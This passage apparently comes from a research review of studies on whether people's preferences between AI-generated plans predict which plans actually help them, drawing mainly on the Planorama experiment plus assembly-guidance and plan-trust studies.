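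Users saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The website then gave them one of the two at random, one step at a time, along with a calculator for mathematics or a Wikipedia search for trivia. They had 180 seconds and could try again after a wrong answer. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions (attempts to answer a question by following a plan). A third of the users skipped the comparisons and did about as well as the rest, so choosing between plans probably didn't affect the results.

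Plans were assigned at random so that the effect of a plan could be separated from the kind of person who chose it. If users had followed the plans they chose, and skilled users tended to pick short plans, short plans would have had a high success rate even if they were no more helpful than long ones. Random assignment also meant that many people used a plan they had rejected. Having everyone try both plans would not have worked, because users would already have known the answer the second time.

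### Separating the plan from its user

Each plan had only eight or nine executions on average, so one plan could still get stronger users than the other by luck. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items from the same set of answers. Here, an item is a question combined with one of its plans. If user $j$ has skill $\theta_j$ and item $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance that the user's first answer is correct is:

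$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

The number $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply the chance rises with skill. The curve has the same shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, but here the model compares a user with an item instead of one plan with another.

In this invented example, $\gamma_i$ is 1 for both plans. Plan B is more helpful because it makes the same question easier, but plan A happens to go to stronger users.

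| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question with this plan | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Skill of the users who received it | 2 | 0 |
| Success rate of those users | 82% | 62% |
| Success rate if all users had a skill of 1 | 62% | 82% |

The raw success rates are higher for plan A, although the same users would succeed more often with plan B. The model can correct for this because the users' answers to other questions provide evidence of their skill.

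The researchers' full model combines users' accuracy with the time they took to reach a correct first answer, which tends to rise with difficulty and fall with skill. The model produces one difficulty estimate per item, and the plan with the lower estimate counts as more helpful. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same overall conclusion, so the result does not depend on this model.

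### How well preferences predicted success

The researchers compared several ways of predicting which plan in each pair would help users more. They asked GPT-4o to judge, had a GPT-4o agent follow the plans with similar tools, and scored the plans with six reward models, which are trained to predict the answers people prefer. The table shows how often each method picked the more helpful plan. Random guessing would average 50%, and a tie counts as half.

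| Method | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The agent's own success | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

With 150 questions of each kind, these figures have a margin of error of about 8 points. Users' preferences are therefore consistent with chance on both kinds of question. The agent's success on trivia is above chance, but the differences between users and GPT-4o are too small to show which was the better judge.

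The measure of helpfulness is noisy, which lowers all these figures. Suppose users would answer correctly 80% of the time with one plan and 60% with the other. With eight attempts per plan, the better plan would score higher only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. With true rates of 80% and 70%, this would fall to about 67%. A perfect judge of plans could therefore score well below 100%, though the information about time would help somewhat. Many of the paired plans may also have been about equally helpful, leaving little to predict.

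A second test largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding which plan in each pair was better. Users were about as accurate and as fast when they happened to receive the plan they had picked as when they received the other one. This also rules out the possibility that each person knew what worked for them but the majority vote hid it.

However, the votes were not random, since GPT-4o's choices matched the users' majority preference on 67% of the mathematics questions and 69% of the trivia questions. People seem to share ideas about what a good plan looks like, but those ideas had little to do with how well people then performed.

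The reward models were even worse at predicting which plan would help the agent more, giving that plan the higher score only 35% to 43% of the time. A developer would therefore have done better to choose the plan with the lower score.

### Brevity and overlap with the question

To find out what people liked, Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, variety of vocabulary and readability. Together, these features explained 12% of the variation in users' preferences in mathematics and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in how much the plans helped users in mathematics and 5% in trivia.

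Users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, but this overlap did not reliably predict helpfulness in trivia or mathematics. Shorter plans did help people in trivia, but brevity had no detectable effect on helpfulness in mathematics.

The same features explained much more of the AI models' preferences (37% in mathematics and 58% in trivia). In trivia, the models tended to prefer plans with more steps, although extra steps made both users and the agent less successful. A planner trained on those preferences could learn to write longer, less helpful plans.

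This preference for shorter plans reverses the usual pattern in votes on chatbot answers, where the longer answer tends to win. Planorama's users were about to carry out a plan under time pressure, so they had reason to avoid extra steps. Experience may also matter. *Pro²Assist* (2026), a study of an assistant in augmented-reality glasses, reports that some participants who already knew the task wanted more concise messages. PlannerArena's raters had no deadline and did not have to carry out the plans, so their votes may have favored longer ones. A correction for length estimated in one setting could therefore make the results worse in another.

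### When people chose the less helpful plan

For 129 of the 300 questions, most users preferred the less helpful plan. The researchers read all of these cases and found three common patterns.

Some plans had flaws that appeared only in use. One question asked for the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Users preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

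Other plans were more appealing to read. For a question about the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton, one plan told users to find his "major films" and the other his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them typed that phrase into the search tool and found the wrong film. The preferred plan had a success rate of 67%, against 100% for the other. In a mathematics question, every user chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary final step about rounding.

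People also favored familiar methods. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and the user has to find the average number of three-point shots. The plan most users preferred works with totals:

$$\frac{345-(4\times15)-(5\times2\times15)}{3\times15}=\frac{135}{45}=3$$

The alternative divides by the number of games first and then works with smaller numbers:

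$$\frac{345/15-4-(5\times2)}{3}=\frac{9}{3}=3$$

Both methods are correct, but the success rate was 30% with totals and 100% with the alternative.

These explanations are interpretations after the fact, and some of the 129 cases probably reflect luck. With eight or nine attempts per plan, the difference between 67% and 100% success can be only three people. The search records are stronger evidence because they show where users went wrong.

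### Valid steps carried out badly

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent on some of the least helpful plans. They labeled each failure as a wrong step, an ambiguously worded step, a skipped step, a miscopied result or a correct step carried out badly. For both users and the agent, most failures were correct steps carried out badly. For example, one plan told users to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per letter. One user counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14.

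People can make more mistakes following one correct plan than another, so an expert who checks plans for errors would miss much of what makes them unhelpful. In a kitchen, too, a beginner can ruin a correct step such as steaming the milk.

### Moving from trivia to physical tasks

Planorama had no camera or physical objects. Its users all had the same tools, and they could undo any step and try again after a wrong answer. In physical tasks, someone who cuts a shelf too short needs a new board, and a kitchen plan can fail because the cook doesn't own a milk steamer. These differences could make it even harder to predict from the text which physical plan will work.

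Other differences give more reason to trust PlannerArena's ratings. The researchers checked Planorama's plans by hand, and both plans in a pair came from the same model under the same instructions, so most were sound. Some of PlannerArena's plans had obvious faults, and raters who reject such a plan are probably right about its usefulness. Many people's cooking experience also helps them spot a bad recipe. The Planorama results are therefore more relevant to choices between two reasonable plans than to PlannerArena's largest gaps.

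Direct evidence from physical tasks is limited. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of guidance for eight people who repeatedly assembled and took apart a pneumatic piston. Full guidance included written steps, highlighted parts and a video of an expert. Medium guidance used a table of instructions. The condition without guidance showed only the name of the current stage and whether the user had passed it.

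Participants rated both kinds of guidance as more helpful than none, but the researchers detected no difference in completion time or the number of failed stages. After they adjusted for practice and other factors, completion time without guidance could plausibly have been from 11% shorter to 12% longer than with full guidance. The ratings may still have reflected a real benefit, because people moved more smoothly and made fewer brief stops with full guidance.

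Participants' preferences also depended on the intended use. Five of the eight chose full guidance for relearning the task from scratch, but only one wanted it for daily use, and four preferred no guidance. Asking only which assistant was better would have hidden this difference.

*GEAR* (2025) compared two ways of requesting parts from a robot during assembly: looking at them through special glasses or using a touch screen. Sixteen participants preferred the glasses and 14 the touch screen, and completion times did not differ significantly. Some who chose the touch screen said they were already used to it. Planorama's users also favored familiar methods.

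Both assembly studies compared ways of helping people with a given task, so neither tested a choice between different plans. A closer test would ask people which of two plans for making a latte they prefer, assign them one at random, and record whether they succeed in making the latte.

### Trust in plausible but flawed plans

A person who trusts a bad plan may not notice the problem until it is too late to fix. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday digital tasks, such as booking a flight. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed and three were correct.

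About half the participants could not edit the plans. The table shows how many of these participants trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and how often it did. Each range covers two groups, one in which the agent acted alone and one in which users could correct its actions.

| Task | Plan | Users who trusted it | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
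| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 42–44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6–23% |

Users trusted the flawed plans about as much as the correct ones. Across all groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 80% of users trusted the plan.

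The flawed plan for the credit card usually worked, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. As in Planorama, a sound plan did not guarantee success. The trip's plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Their edits raised the success rate on the currency task to between 10% and 13%, but made the three correct plans slightly worse on average.

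People can do better when a plan is easy to check. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. The plans came from GPT-4o, which was correct half the time, and from a conventional planning program, which was always correct. Participants accepted or rejected GPT-4o's plans correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They also trusted the conventional program more, rating it 5.68 out of 7 and GPT-4o 3.97.

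The robot's rules were simple and complete, so a careful reader could follow each move and notice if the robot tried to pick up a ball in another room. Household plans are harder to check this way because someone who has never put up a shelf may not know whether it needs a bracket or how much weight the wall can hold.

Asking for a revision may also lead people to trust the new plan more than they should. When participants could ask GPT-4o to rewrite part of a plan, their trust rose from 3.85 to 4.45, while their accuracy in judging plans fell from 76% to 69%. Neither change was statistically significant.

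### What preference ratings can capture

Planorama asked users to predict which plan would make them more accurate and faster, and they predicted badly. PlannerArena asked which plan people would prefer to follow, so their answers could reflect considerations other than accuracy and speed. For example, someone might reasonably pick a slower recipe because it leaves less washing-up.

Balepur and colleagues warn that optimizing only for measured helpfulness could become paternalistic, and they suggest adapting helpful plans to users' preferences. Their measure of helpfulness includes accuracy and speed but not how tiring or unpleasant a plan is.

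Users may also value keeping control over how a robot helps them, which a completion rate doesn't measure. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a paper on robots that learn users' preferences, cites findings that people do. It also notes that adapting to how people like to work can make joint assembly more efficient.

Ratings can also help explain a good or bad result. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, users rated the assistant's instructions 3.42 out of 5 for clarity but its answers only 2.67 for relevance, which gives the developers a specific problem to fix.

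Zheng and colleagues found that a model could get more tasks finished in time in their simulated kitchen yet score much lower for the quality of its help. With realistic response delays, simulated users finished in time in 42.7% of cases with Muse Glimmer and 28.4% with GPT-6 Astra. But Muse Glimmer scored about 21 out of 100 for interaction quality and Astra 68. This score covers accuracy, relevance, practical guidance, response to the user's wishes and conciseness. To check it, the researchers had 45 people cook in the simulation with three unnamed assistants and rank them. The score agreed with their preferences in 78.5% of the comparisons between two assistants.

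Those participants ranked the assistants after using them, whereas PlannerArena's raters had only read the plans. Someone who has finished a task can report how confusing or tiring the guidance was rather than predict it. But experience doesn't make people reliable judges of their own success. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with or without AI help and then on their own. Those who had received help rated their later unaided play as more successful, although they did not score significantly better. Across participants, the correlation between perceived and actual success was 0.41, so self-ratings accounted for only about 17% of the variation in scores.
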